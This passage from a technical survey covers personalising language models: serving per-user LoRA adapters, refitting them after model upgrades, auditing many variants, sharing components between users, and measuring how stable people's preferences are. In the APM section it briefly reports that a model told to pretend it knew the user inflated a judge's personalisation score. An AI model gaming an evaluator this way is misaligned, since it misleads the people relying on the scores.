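The large matrix $W$ is the same for everyone, so the server can calculate $Wh$ for the whole batch at once. Only the small second term differs between users. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to process 12 times as much text as existing systems, while adding two milliseconds per token. *S-LoRA* (2023) reports serving 2,000 adapters at the same time, whereas a system that kept a full copy of the weights for each adapter could serve fewer than five. S-LoRA's speed fell slightly as the number of adapters grew to about 100 and then levelled off.

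Gârbacea cites both systems to argue that concerns about scale are "valid but overstated". Gârbacea thinks that adapters can be stored and switched efficiently across millions of users, and that the remaining difficulties, such as limited memory bandwidth, are engineering problems.

The two systems handled thousands of adapters, though, and personal adapters are especially hard to serve. Companies often train an adapter for a task, and many customers use it. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that some adapters are much more popular than others in real services, so a server can keep those ready. A personal adapter has only one user, so a batch of 256 requests from different people needs 256 adapters.

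In *LoRazor* (2026), raising the number of different adapters in a mixed batch of 256 requests from 8 to 128 increased the time for each generation step from 22 to 49 milliseconds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 36 to 80 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Part of this time was wasted because the software reserved enough work for the whole batch for every adapter, however few requests used that adapter. Reserving only what each adapter needed cut the time spent on adapters by about 28%.

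Mind Lab tested a catalogue of a million adapters for a 30-billion-parameter model. All of them could be called up by name, but a server with four graphics processors (GPUs) held at most 550 in its main memory and ran 64 different ones in a single batch. 95% of requests finished within 21 seconds when the adapters were already in memory, and within 200 seconds when the server had to fetch them first. Missing adapters loaded one after another at about 1.4 seconds each, so the last of 16 waited 23 seconds. Storing each adapter in fewer, larger pieces made loading more than eight times faster.

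A rough calculation suggests that memory for adapters wouldn't be the main limit. If 10,000 of a million users are active at once and each sends a message every minute, the service receives about 167 messages per second. In Mind Lab's test, one server could start every reply within five seconds at up to two requests per second. The service would therefore need about 83 servers to write the replies, and together these could hold around 45,000 adapters, more than the 10,000 in use. If each user stayed on the same server during a conversation, only the first message would have to wait for an adapter to load.

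This supports Gârbacea's claim, but Mind Lab's million adapters were rank 1, the smallest possible, and larger ones fill memory sooner. *LoRAForge* (2026) notes that even dozens to hundreds of adapters can take up substantial memory on a shared GPU, and that fetching adapters that don't fit delays requests once the connection to main memory is saturated. In *Scute* (2026), one GPU held 1,024 adapters, of two kinds that take only a few megabytes each. It served 1.5 times as many requests within its time limit as it did after the same adapters were converted to rank-64 LoRA, which takes 340 MB per user.

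PAS and P-DPO largely avoid the problem, since neither requires a separate set of matrix multiplications for each user.

### When the base model changes

An adapter is a correction to one set of weights, so it may stop working when the developer replaces the model, which happens often. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) counts at least three changes to Apple's on-device model between mid-2025 and June 2026.

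They measured the damage using film tags from 19 people. In an upgrade from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, the number of layers fell from 28 to 24 and the vocabulary grew by 63%, so the old adapters no longer fitted. Switching to a general film-tagging adapter for the new model lowered accuracy by 15.4 points. In another update, only the model's weights changed, not its architecture. The old adapters still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

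Retraining on each person's old tags more than restored the accuracy lost in the Qwen upgrades, but it requires the phone to keep those tags indefinitely. Heirloom instead uses the old personalised model as a teacher. The phone runs it on stored film descriptions, records the probability it gives each tag, then unloads it and trains a new adapter to reproduce those probabilities. The new adapter scored within 1.7 points of full retraining when tagging films, but retraining was still better for writing headlines. Moving to a 4-billion-parameter model took 38 minutes on a OnePlus 15 phone and used 20% of the battery.

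That is acceptable for one phone charging overnight. A company that holds a million adapters on its own servers would have to run a million such jobs with every new model, and more whenever users' preferences changed. According to *ReLoRA* (2026), companies with many task adapters face the same choice. Retraining them all is reliable but delays the launch, while reusing the old ones is immediate but works only for some updates. For private adapters, this repeated work is probably a bigger obstacle than storage.

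PAS is easier to move to a new model, because the developer can keep the questionnaire answers and fit new probes without questioning the user again. A written profile needs no refitting.

### Testing a million variants

Gârbacea also considers the objection that nobody can audit AI systems or hold them accountable if every user has a model that behaves differently. The proposed answer is "bounded personalization", in which style and emphasis vary between users but accuracy and safety rules stay the same for everyone. This is a goal, and developers would still have to check that each trained adapter meets it.

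Suppose a developer tests a model's safety with 1,000 prompts. Testing one shared model takes 1,000 responses, while testing a million private adapters takes a billion, and the tests must be repeated after every refit. Testing a random sample takes less compute but can miss unsafe adapters. If 3,000 randomly chosen adapters all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the full set would fail. Among a million users, that could still mean almost 1,000 unsafe adapters.

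Gârbacea points out that shared models already behave inconsistently across users and contexts, and a profile in the prompt can change a model's behaviour too. But people can read a written profile, and a developer can test one model with many sample profiles before release. P-DPO represents every user as a weighted blend of the same ten embeddings, so the developer can also test those ten and a range of blends in advance. Private adapters are harder to check, especially if they never leave the user's phone. Training on the device protects the user's data and spares the developer most of the computing, but the developer never sees the model that the person is using.

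## How much of the per-user training can be shared between users?

OPPU trains a shared model on the task before it trains any private adapters, so each adapter should contain only what is specific to its user. Sui and colleagues tested this by comparing adapters that OPPU had trained separately for different users, and found that they repeated much of the same content.

### What private adapters have in common

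An adapter adds a matrix of changes, $D_u$, to each weight matrix it adapts. The update energy is the sum of the squared entries of $D_u$, and it measures the total size of the change. Each adapted matrix in Llama-2-7B produces 4,096 output numbers, so an adapter can change the output in 4,096 independent directions.

Sui and colleagues took one group of users and found the 32 directions that accounted for most of the energy in their adapters. They then calculated how much of the energy in other people's adapters lay along the same directions:

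$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\lVert Q^\top D_u \rVert^2}{\lVert D_u \rVert^2}$$

The columns of $Q$ are the 32 directions, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ means the sum of squares. If the change were just two numbers, 3 and 4, its energy would be $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$, and the first direction alone would cover 9 of that, or 36%.

The 32 directions covered 54% to 68% of the energy, depending on the task, while 32 random directions would cover 0.78% (32 out of 4,096). But some of this overlap is unrelated to personal taste. As a control, the researchers pooled everyone's records, assigned them at random to invented users and trained an adapter for each.

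| Task | Energy covered by directions from other real users | Energy covered by directions from shuffled users |
|---|---|---|
| Film tags | 54% | 38% |
| News categories | 62% | 41% |
| Paper titles | 68% | 54% |
| Tweets | 62% | 46% |

A shuffled user has no consistent taste, so the last column probably reflects general learning about the task that every private adapter repeats. Keeping each person's records together adds 14 to 21 points, and this gain better measures how much people resemble one another in the ways they differ from the average.

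Two users can also count as overlapping when they push the output in opposite ways along the same direction, so coverage doesn't show that they want the same thing. Nor does the share of energy covered measure usefulness. In another test, Sui and colleagues estimated from a person's history which changes to the activations would help with new requests. Eight shared directions kept 29% to 35% of the benefit, although they covered only 13% to 17% of the energy.

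The most useful directions also vary from one request to the next. For each request, the researchers ranked eight shared directions by how much strengthening each one would help. For news categories, the rankings for two requests from the same person had an average correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.06 for requests from different people. For film tags, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.01. Differences between one person's requests accounted for 61% of the variation for news and 83% for films. A private adapter applies the same change to every request, so it can't adjust to these differences.

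### Building an adapter from other people's adapters

*Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024), from the group that developed OPPU, describes Per-Pcs, which assembles a new user's adapter from parts of existing adapters instead of training one. The researchers sort users with similar histories into 50 clusters and train a private adapter for the most active person in each, assuming that this person agrees to share it. They then cut each adapter into pieces, one for each layer, and train a short vector for each piece, called a gate, to recognise inputs for which the piece is useful.

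When a new user joins, the system runs their history through the model. At each layer it compares the activations with the gates, chooses the pieces that match best and adds them together:

$$\Delta W_u = \sum_{s} w_s B_s A_s$$

Here $B_s A_s$ is the piece from sharer $s$, and the weight $w_s$ is larger when that piece's gate matches better. The new user might get mostly one sharer's piece in an early layer and mostly another's in a later layer.

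Tan and colleagues report that Per-Pcs kept 99.3% of OPPU's performance on classification while using a seventh of the computation and a 38th of the storage. That figure is an average across tasks, and Per-Pcs did better than OPPU at predicting citations but worse at tagging films. On films, the scores were 34.0% without personalisation, 41.0% with Per-Pcs and 46.3% with OPPU, so Per-Pcs achieved a little over half of OPPU's improvement. When Sui and colleagues reran the comparison on people with long histories, Per-Pcs achieved less than a quarter of OPPU's improvement.

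The storage figure depends on what the system keeps. Tan and colleagues store only a list of the chosen pieces and their weights. Sui and colleagues count the whole assembled adapter, which takes 16.8 MB per person and saves no storage.

*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Profile-to-PEFT, which generates an adapter from a description of the user. It uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The base model summarises the user's history, and the system adds two past items related to the current request. A frozen text encoder turns this profile into a vector. The hypernetwork then produces the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter from that vector and a label for each layer.

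The hypernetwork learns from other users. It generates an adapter from each person's earlier history, and training adjusts the hypernetwork so that the adapted model predicts what that person did next. Training took 7.5 hours. Generating an adapter then took 0.57 seconds per user, compared with about 20 seconds to train one with OPPU, so the method saves time once there are more than about 1,450 users. A developer who replaces the base model would also retrain one hypernetwork instead of a million adapters.

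*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) proposes the same approach for phones, on the grounds that training private adapters on the phone itself is generally infeasible for the best on-device models.

In a test on randomly chosen users with Qwen2.5-7B, Profile-to-PEFT averaged 58.0% on classification, compared with 56.8% for private adapters and 57.5% for putting the full history in the prompt. Using the full history took 462 milliseconds per request, while the generated adapters took 40 milliseconds. Private adapters still did better on some tasks, including news categories and product ratings.

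It is less clear how much of the gain is personal. In a separate test, accuracy was 58.1% with the right profile and 53.2% for the unpersonalised model. Shuffling the profiles lowered accuracy to 53.5%, which suggests that the profile matters a great deal, but using a random user's profile lowered it only to 57.0%, which suggests that it matters little.

### Small personal corrections to a shared change

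Other methods still train something for each person but keep it small. In *PerFit*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran each user's requests through a model with and without relevant personal information in the prompt, and used the difference in activations as a vector for that user. One to four directions explained 80% of the variation in these vectors, and 4 to 40 explained 90%. Most of the vectors also pointed in roughly the same direction, with individual differences around it.

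Liu and colleagues call the common part a "collective shift". Some of it may be due to prompt length, since only the personalised prompts contained extra text.

PerFit learns the collective shift from everyone's data and then a personal shift for each user. Both have the form

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x + R^\top\left(Wx + b - Rx\right)$$

where $x$ is a layer's activations. The matrix $R$ reads a few numbers from $x$, $Wx + b$ computes what those numbers should be, and $R^\top$ writes the difference back. PerFit used 92.3% fewer parameters than OPPU on average across six tasks.

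Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, adapt a model to predict how a person will answer new survey questions from their answers to 20 to 40 earlier ones. They train one LoRA adapter on everybody's answers and split it into three matrices, $U\Sigma V^\top$. $V$ measures the input along a few shared directions, $\Sigma$ scales each measurement, and $U$ turns the results into a change in the output. Each user then gets a small correction $C_u$ to the scaling. Leaving out constant scaling factors, the resulting change to each weight matrix is

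$$D_u = U(\Sigma + C_u)V^\top + \alpha_u\beta_u^\top$$

Suppose the adapter has two directions, the shared scaling factors are 2 and 1, and an input measures 1 along each. The shared adapter turns this into (2, 1). If a user's correction is −1 for the first direction and +2 for the second, the result is (1, 3). The correction can also mix the directions.

With 64 directions, $C_u$ contains 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix, compared with 524,288 in a private adapter of the same rank. The last term, $\alpha_u\beta_u^\top$, adds 8,192 numbers and gives the user a private direction in addition to the shared ones. Fitting one user's parameters takes one or two minutes on a data-centre GPU. Li and colleagues say the method suits people who share a task and have supplied little data, and don't present it as a general solution.

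### Sharing rewards instead of adapters

Preference pairs allow the personal part to be smaller still. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write each person's reward as a blend of $B$ shared reward functions:

$$r(x,y,u) = w^u_1 R_1(x,y) + \dots + w^u_B R_B(x,y)$$

LoRe learns reward functions $R_1$ to $R_B$ from many users' choices, then combines them using a set of weights for each user. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. When someone new joins, LoRe keeps these functions fixed and fits only the weights to that person's preference pairs. Streaming services use a similar idea to predict ratings for films that a customer hasn't seen. FaST's reward has almost the same form, but GPT-4o proposes its features.

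To produce text, a developer can train one language model for each of the $B$ shared rewards and combine the models according to the user's weights. The number of models then doesn't grow with the number of users.

Since the weights can't be negative, the system can't represent a user's preferences by reversing a shared reward. If one shared reward favours long answers and none favours short ones, the most the system can do for a user who wants short answers is give the long-answer reward a weight of zero.

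Shenfeld and colleagues ask each new user fewer questions by always choosing the one that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights. Five answers were enough to beat a standard reward model, and 10 to 20 were enough to determine the weights. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) shares less between users, giving each user's reward model a LoRA adapter in which one thin matrix is common to everyone and the other is private.

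### How LINEUP handles one request

Sui and colleagues used their findings to design LINEUP, which fits only eight numbers for each user. They train a shared bank of 32 small LoRA adapters, which they call factors, together on other people's data, so no factor belongs to a particular person.

Take a journalist who asks for a headline for a new article. The system averages the model's token vectors over the journalist's past articles and headlines and compresses the result to 256 numbers, $e_u$. It does the same with the new request to get $e_x$. Two learned matrices turn these into a score for each factor:

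$$s_u = W_H e_u, \qquad z_{u,x} = s_u + \lambda W_Q e_x$$

The system keeps the 16 factors with the highest history scores $s_u$. Of these, it uses the four with the highest combined scores $z_{u,x}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the request counts. It converts the four scores to weights $w_k$ that add up to 1 and blends the factors $F_k$ into a temporary adapter:

$$D_{u,x} = \sum_k w_k F_k$$

To see how the two steps interact in a smaller case, suppose there are four factors, and the system keeps three based on history and uses two.

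| Factor | History score | Adjustment for the request | Combined score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 38% |
| B | 1.5 | +1.0 | 2.5 | 62% |
| C | 1.0 | +0.5 | 1.5 | – |
| D | 0.2 | +3.0 | 3.2 | – |

Factor D suits the request best, but the system has already dropped it because it didn't suit the user's history. For film tags, news categories and ratings, LINEUP keeps only four factors and uses all of them, so the request affects only their weights.

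The eight personal numbers, $c_u$, then correct the activations $h$ in up to three of the model's middle layers:

$$h' = h + V c_u$$

The matrix $V$ is the same for everyone in a given layer. A shared formula guesses a starting value $c_0$ from the user's history, and ten training steps on examples from that history improve it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(c) + \lambda_{\text{res}} \lVert c - c_0 \rVert^2$$

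where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error on the examples. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting guess, so a short history can't easily lead the system astray.

The code takes 16 bytes. LINEUP also needs the user's 32 history scores, which it can recompute from the history or store in another 64 bytes. Its shared parts take 151 MB, so it uses less total storage than OPPU once there are at least 17 users.

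Removing parts of LINEUP shows which ones matter most:

| Version | Accuracy on film tags |
|---|---|
| Factors drawn at random for each user, no code | 49.7% |
| Factors chosen by history, no adjustment for the request, no code | 58.5% |
| Factors chosen by history and request, no code | 63.4% |
| The same, with the starting guess for the code | 63.9% |
| The same, with the fitted code | 64.5% |

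The only training that LINEUP does for an individual is fitting the code, which adds 0.6 points. Nearly all the personalisation comes from using the person's history to choose among shared parts.

### How the methods compare on LaMP

Sui and colleagues ran these methods on six LaMP tasks with Llama-2-7B. They also included MTA, which merges other users' adapters and then trains a private one on top. The last three columns of the table show word overlap, from 0 to 1, with what the person wrote. Higher scores are better except for ratings, where the score is the average error in stars.

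| Method | Film tags | News categories | Ratings (error) | Headlines | Paper titles | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task training only | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.221 | 0.186 | 0.477 | 0.520 |
| Retrieval of one past item | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.504 | 0.561 |
| OPPU | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.181 | 0.216 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| PerFit | 63.2% | 81.8% | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.524 | 0.526 |
| Per-Pcs | 50.3% | – | 0.217 | 0.187 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
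| Profile-to-PEFT | 52.1% | 80.4% | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.518 | 0.548 |
| MTA | 52.6% | – | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.537 | – |
| LINEUP | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.152 | 0.222 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

LINEUP came first on both measures for every task, 12 results in all. Private adapters beat retrieval by 6.7 points on film tags but lost to it by 1.6 points on news categories.

The retrieval baseline is weak, however, because it adds only one past item to the prompt. In the original OPPU experiments, a private adapter with four retrieved items reached 64.5% on film tags, the same as LINEUP. Sui and colleagues tested neither that combination nor the method in *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), which gives the model learned vectors instead of retrieved text and beat the best version of OPPU by 7.2 points on film tags. LINEUP may not be the most accurate method available, but it matches a private adapter plus retrieval while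 training almost nothing for each user.

Some of its leads are also very small. On news categories it beat PerFit by 0.4 points, less than the variation between its own training runs. The ratings test has only 112 questions, so an average error of 0.152 stars amounts to about 17 stars in total, compared with about 19 for PerFit. Each task had 49 to 101 test users. Their histories were unusually long, which may explain why private adapters did better against Profile-to-PEFT here than in Tan and colleagues' test on randomly chosen users.

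LINEUP reached 80.6% on news categories with one past record per user, slightly more than OPPU reached with the full history. Retrieval and PerFit fell to 75.0% and 67.9%, below the model with no personalisation.

In headline writing, LINEUP scored 0.219 with one past headline and 0.222 with the full history, which averaged 270 records. OPPU scored 0.215 and 0.216 respectively. A model can't learn much about a journalist's style from one headline, so most of the improvement over the unpersonalised score of 0.186 probably doesn't come from personalisation. The extra training may make the model better at writing headlines in general.

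Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, and newer models make better use of history in the prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, putting the full history in the prompt came within half a point of Profile-to-PEFT on classification. A stronger base model could shrink the advantage of all these adapters, shared or private.

Every LaMP task also has a recorded answer for the model to reproduce. Sui and colleagues added three longer writing tasks, and LINEUP beat OPPU on all of them, with its largest lead on product reviews (0.402 to 0.346). But the scores on these tasks also measure how closely the model imitates the person, not whether the person would like the response.

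### When stereotypes can't help

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, test whether a system can satisfy users' tastes in responses when it can't guess those tastes from stereotypes. Their simulated users each have a writing trait, such as being enthusiastic or dry. A random table $C$ links the traits to preferences about responses:

$$p_u = C a_u$$

Here $a_u$ records the user's trait and $p_u$ the resulting preferences. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in another. The system sees only what the users wrote. To please a new user, it has to learn how traits relate to preferences from other users' ratings, so APM directly tests how much learning from some users helps the system serve others.

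A judge model scores how strongly a response shows each style. Each score is multiplied by the user's preference for that style in $p_u$, and the sum is the user's reward. The entries of $C$ are equally likely to be positive or negative, so a system that ignores the user has an expected reward of zero, even if the judge favours certain styles. Ordinary judges are easy to fool. When Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about them, its personalisation score rose from 0.81 to 1.78.

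They compared three approaches:

- Routing trains a classifier to predict a new user's strongest preference from their past messages, then adds an instruction such as "be persuasive" to the prompt.
- Retrieval finds the three most similar training users and adds examples or summaries of their preferences to the prompt. (In the LaMP tests, retrieval means looking up the user's own past.)
- Prompt optimisation converts the user's past messages into a learned vector and places it before the prompt. It trains the conversion together with a shared LoRA adapter using DPO, which makes it a form of preference-conditioned DPO.

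The table shows how often each method beat the unpersonalised model, leaving out ties.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 58% | 64% |
| Retrieval with examples | 50% | 54% |
| Retrieval with summaries | 49% | 54% |
| Prompt optimisation | 50% | – |
| Routing with the true preference | 62% | 74% |

Prompt optimisation had no effect. Spohn and colleagues attribute this to a noisy training signal and a text encoder that captures what people write about more than how they write. The second problem comes more from the encoder than from DPO, and P-DPO avoids it by learning each user's vector directly from that user's choices.

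Routing improved from 55% to 64% as the number of training users rose from 500 to 4,000, and from 60% to 69% as the number of past conversations per person rose from one to four. It had an advantage, though, because the developers supplied the list of ten styles in advance. With only two styles to choose from, routing won 82% of the time.

Routing also made Qwen less reliable. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 81.0% to 70.5%, and on a test of age bias it fell from 92.9% to 78.8%. Both scores fell even when the instruction matched the user's true preference, so part of the drop comes from the style instructions themselves rather than from wrong guesses.

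### Who loses when users share

Every user in an APM run follows the same table, so no enthusiastic user dislikes what the other enthusiastic users like. Some real people do, and shared methods may serve them worst. Training chooses the shared parts that help most users, and someone whose tastes lie outside every blend of those parts gets only the nearest approximation. Dong and colleagues saw this with the simulated user who usually disagreed with the majority. A separate reward model captured that user's preferences better than a shared one did.

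Sui and colleagues report only averages across users, so some users might do better with private adapters even though LINEUP leads overall. Profile-to-PEFT offers some direct evidence. Tan and colleagues set aside the users whose profiles were least like the rest and trained the hypernetwork on everyone else. On the users set aside, the hypernetwork averaged 58.1% on classification, compared with 52.8% for private adapters and 53.2% with no personalisation. But private adapters predicted these users' product ratings better, with an average error of 0.198 stars, compared with 0.258 for the hypernetwork.

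Sharing can therefore work for unusual users, and a private adapter doesn't always help them. However, the people in the test were selected for their unusual profile text, and someone can write about obscure films while tagging them as everyone else would. A stricter test would use people who choose differently from others in the same situation.

The variety of the training users seems to matter more than their number. When Tan and colleagues drew training users from 50 clusters instead of 10, the classification score for unusual users rose from about 0.51 to 0.56, while adding more users from the same clusters made little difference. A developer could also hold back part of each person's history, check how well the shared model predicts it, and train a private correction only for people whose history it predicts poorly. Aplaud's extra direction for each user would be an efficient way to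 add that correction.

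## How much do people's preferences change, and how fast?

Every method described so far learns from what a person said or did in the past, so its results can become outdated as that person's preferences change. How quickly this happens determines how often a developer has to refit each user's adapter, which could suit its user for five years or for less than a month.

Few researchers have measured how quickly preferences change, partly because a different answer doesn't always mean a different preference. Someone might want one thing today and another next month for at least four reasons.

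| Reason | Example | What the profile should do |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | A new programmer wants every step explained, and a year later wants only the code | Replace the old entry |
| Different context | Someone wants short answers at work and long ones about a hobby | Keep both, with the situation each applies to |
| Passing interest | Someone asks about hotels in Japan for three weeks before a holiday | Use the entry, then let it expire |
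| Measurement noise | Someone rates spicy food 5 out of 7 one day and 6 the next, with no change in taste | Average the ratings |

Two observations of one person can't tell these apart. That takes repeated observations and, ideally, some knowledge of what happened in between.

### Ratings before and after a planned event

The most direct evidence comes from a study of 160 people in *HorizonBench*, by Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026; not the team that developed P-DPO). *HorizonBench* is mainly a benchmark that tests whether models keep up with simulated users whose preferences change, so the researchers needed to know how often real people's preferences change.

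Participants completed seven surveys over 13 weeks, about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated the same 52 everyday preferences, on topics such as food, daily routines, risk and styles of work, using a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, then chose and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether it had happened and rated the six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

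Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. The middle of the scale is neutral, so a three-point move can turn a clear liking (6) into a mild dislike (3). Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this test (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). This percentage depends heavily on how large a move the test requires.

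| Smallest move that counts | Share of events that met the test | Average number of ratings that moved | Average size of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 |

People's preferences often change a little, but large changes are uncommon, even among preferences that people expected to shift. At the three-point threshold, large changes after events that met the test make up about 8% of all ratings. The true share is somewhat higher because the test excludes events after which only one rating, or all six, moved that far.

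The researchers don't report how often ratings move this much without an event. Some of the large shifts that followed 17.5% of events would therefore have happened anyway, because people answer quickly or in a different mood. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points for such reasons, independently of the others, about 18% of events would meet the test even if no event had any effect. If the chance were 5%, about 3% would.

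The changes may not all be random noise. Independent noise at the 13% rate would change an average of 2.2 ratings in the events that met the test, but the actual average was 2.6. Ratings tended to change together, which could happen if an event affected several related preferences, but also if a few careless participants rated inconsistently throughout.

The released data record which planned events people delayed or cancelled, so a researcher could get a better estimate by checking how much the six preferences changed when the event never took place. The comparison would still be imperfect, because an illness that makes someone cancel a trip can also change their preferences.

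Other features of the study could have raised or lowered the figure. Participants chose preferences that they thought the event might affect, which probably makes the figure higher than it would be for preferences in general. But these were planned experiences, and an unplanned one, such as losing a job, might change preferences more. The estimate compares ratings only two weeks apart, so it mixes lasting changes with brief enthusiasm. It also doesn't give a yearly rate, because the researchers asked everyone for a new event in every survey, however eventful their lives normally were.

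The participants were also an unusual group. About 87% said they worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40. They rated preferences about everyday life, which may change at a different speed from preferences about chatbot responses.

Asking people how long a preference will last may not help much. Li and colleagues cite earlier economic research on "projection bias", the tendency to expect future tastes to resemble present ones more than they will. They also had participants predict their own later ratings, so their dataset could test for this bias, but they don't report the result.

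### Traits, states and three Reddit posts

Psychologists call a person's stable level of something, such as anxiety, a trait, and the level at a particular moment a state. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, write a measurement of user $u$ in context $c$ as

$$\psi_{u,c} = \tau_u + \sigma_{u,c} + \epsilon_{u,c}$$

where $\tau_u$ is the trait, $\sigma_{u,c}$ is the state and $\epsilon_{u,c}$ is measurement error. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of all the variation that comes from stable differences between people:

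$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{Var}(\tau)}{\text{Var}(\tau) + \text{Var}(\sigma) + \text{Var}(\epsilon)}$$

An ICC of 1 means that each person scores the same in every context, and an ICC of 0 means that knowing who someone is doesn't help predict their score.

The researchers took 5,001 Reddit posts, three by each of 1,667 users, each in a different forum. They used two methods to extract psychological features from each post, and GPT-4o used these features to fill in questionnaires as if it were the post's author. The answers gave scores on 26 scales for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was 26% with one method and 28% with the other.

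Harry and colleagues conclude that "state beats trait" because roughly a quarter of the variation is between people and the rest is within each person. The same person may sound anxious in a forum about depression and ambitious in one about personal finance. But the three quarters within people also includes measurement error, which the calculation didn't separate from changes in state.

The estimate that a quarter of the variation is between people is also too high. Suppose, for example, that three people each write three posts, and each post is scored for anxiety from 0 to 10.

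| Person | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cleo | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The three averages have a variance of 3, and each person's own scores have a variance of 9. Because each average covers three posts, chance alone would give the averages a variance of $9/3 = 3$, which is all the variance they have. After subtracting the contribution of chance, the ICC is zero. Without that correction, the ICC would be $3/(3+9)$, or 25%, and Cleo would look like an anxious person.

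With three posts per person, the uncorrected calculation gives about 25% even if people have no stable differences. The reported 26% to 28% is barely above that. Harry and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that sampling error inflates their estimate. A later paper, *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), applies a correction to the same data and gets an average of 1.3% for the Big Five.

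This is more likely because the scores measured personality badly than because people have almost no stable personality. When the two extraction methods scored the same posts, their results for the same scale had an average correlation of only 0.06.

The ICC was similar on every scale, and the original paper argues that noise would have made it vary more. But the ICC would also be similar if the number of posts largely determined it. A better argument is that scores differed between forums in ways the researchers had predicted. For example, posts in a suicide-support forum scored higher on neuroticism and lower on feelings of competence. Some of the variation within people is therefore real, although a post about suicidal thoughts would contain distressed language whoever wrote it.

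The ICC determines how many observations a profile needs to capture something lasting about a person. For 80% of the variation in people's averages to reflect stable differences, each person needs about $4(1-\text{ICC})/\text{ICC}$ observations. That is 11 posts if the ICC is 27%, but about 300 if it is 1.3%. A system that infers someone's personality from three posts mostly captures what those posts were about.

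Harry and colleagues also call language models "state-blind", because three models gave similar answers whichever of six psychological types the prompt described. But the prompt told the model to answer as a person of that type, so the test measured imitation. It did not show whether a model would adjust its help for an anxious user.

### The case for stability

Personality researchers generally find that people's traits are fairly stable over years. Someone who is more outgoing than most of their friends at 30 will probably still be so at 35. Their behavior can still vary a lot from day to day. Harry and Feng describe Whole Trait Theory, in which a trait is a distribution of states around a stable level. An introvert may talk all evening at one party and say nothing at the next, while the amount they talk on average hardly changes from month to month.

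Earlier work by the psychologist William Fleeson gives a more believable ICC than the Reddit posts do. Harry and colleagues report that his estimates for Big Five behaviour were typically between 20% and 40%. With an ICC of 30%, nine or ten observations would be enough to meet the 80% standard.

A personality questionnaire asks people how they usually are, with statements such as "Worry about things", so they do the averaging themselves. Questionnaire-based probes such as PAS rely on this, which is reasonable. A user who answers the questions once probably won't have to repeat them every few months.

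Stable traits don't guarantee stable preferences, though. Li and colleagues note that economic preferences, such as willingness to take risks, are only weakly associated with measures of personality. A user's answers to a personality questionnaire could therefore stay accurate for years and still reveal little about what the user wants from a chatbot.

Some evidence suggests that people's preferences about chatbots last. In *PRISM-X*, P-DPO used embeddings trained on two-year-old choices and still got slightly higher ratings than ordinary DPO, so those choices presumably still reflected some of what people preferred. The experiment had no embeddings trained on fresh choices, so it can't show how outdated the old ones were.

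### What an average hides

Even a perfectly stable person can be badly served by a profile that stores only their average. Suppose two people want answers of these lengths, in words:

| Person | Work questions | Hobby questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Eva | 100 | 300 | 200 |

Their averages are identical, and so are the averages for the two kinds of question. A profile that stored "200 words" would be wrong for both people every time. Harry and Feng isolate this kind of difference by removing what is typical of the person and of the context:

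$$R_{p,c} = Z_{p,c} - \bar{Z}_{p} - \bar{Z}_{c} + \bar{Z}$$

Here $Z_{p,c}$ is what person $p$ wants in context $c$, and the other terms are the average for the person, the average for the context and the overall average. For Dan's work questions, $R = 300 - 200 - 200 + 200 = 100$, so he wants 100 words more than we would expect from the averages.

Harry and Feng prove that a simulation based on a fixed description of a person can't reproduce the part of $R$ that is unique to that person. The proof assumes that neither the description nor the situations people end up in carry information about their individual reactions. The result depends mostly on that assumption, and they acknowledge that a description built from someone's own behaviour in several contexts would violate it. For example, "Long answers about work, short ones about hobbies" is a fixed description that serves Dan well, but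 a system needs to have seen him in both situations to write it.

### Interests that come and go

Social media offers far more observations per person than surveys do. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 200 user histories from more than a million records of people liking, watching or skipping posts. Each history covers 30 days and averages more than 4,000 actions. Only about 5% of the signals are explicit, such as a like or a comment. Nearly two thirds of the actions are skips, which may mean that the person disliked the post or was just in a hurry.

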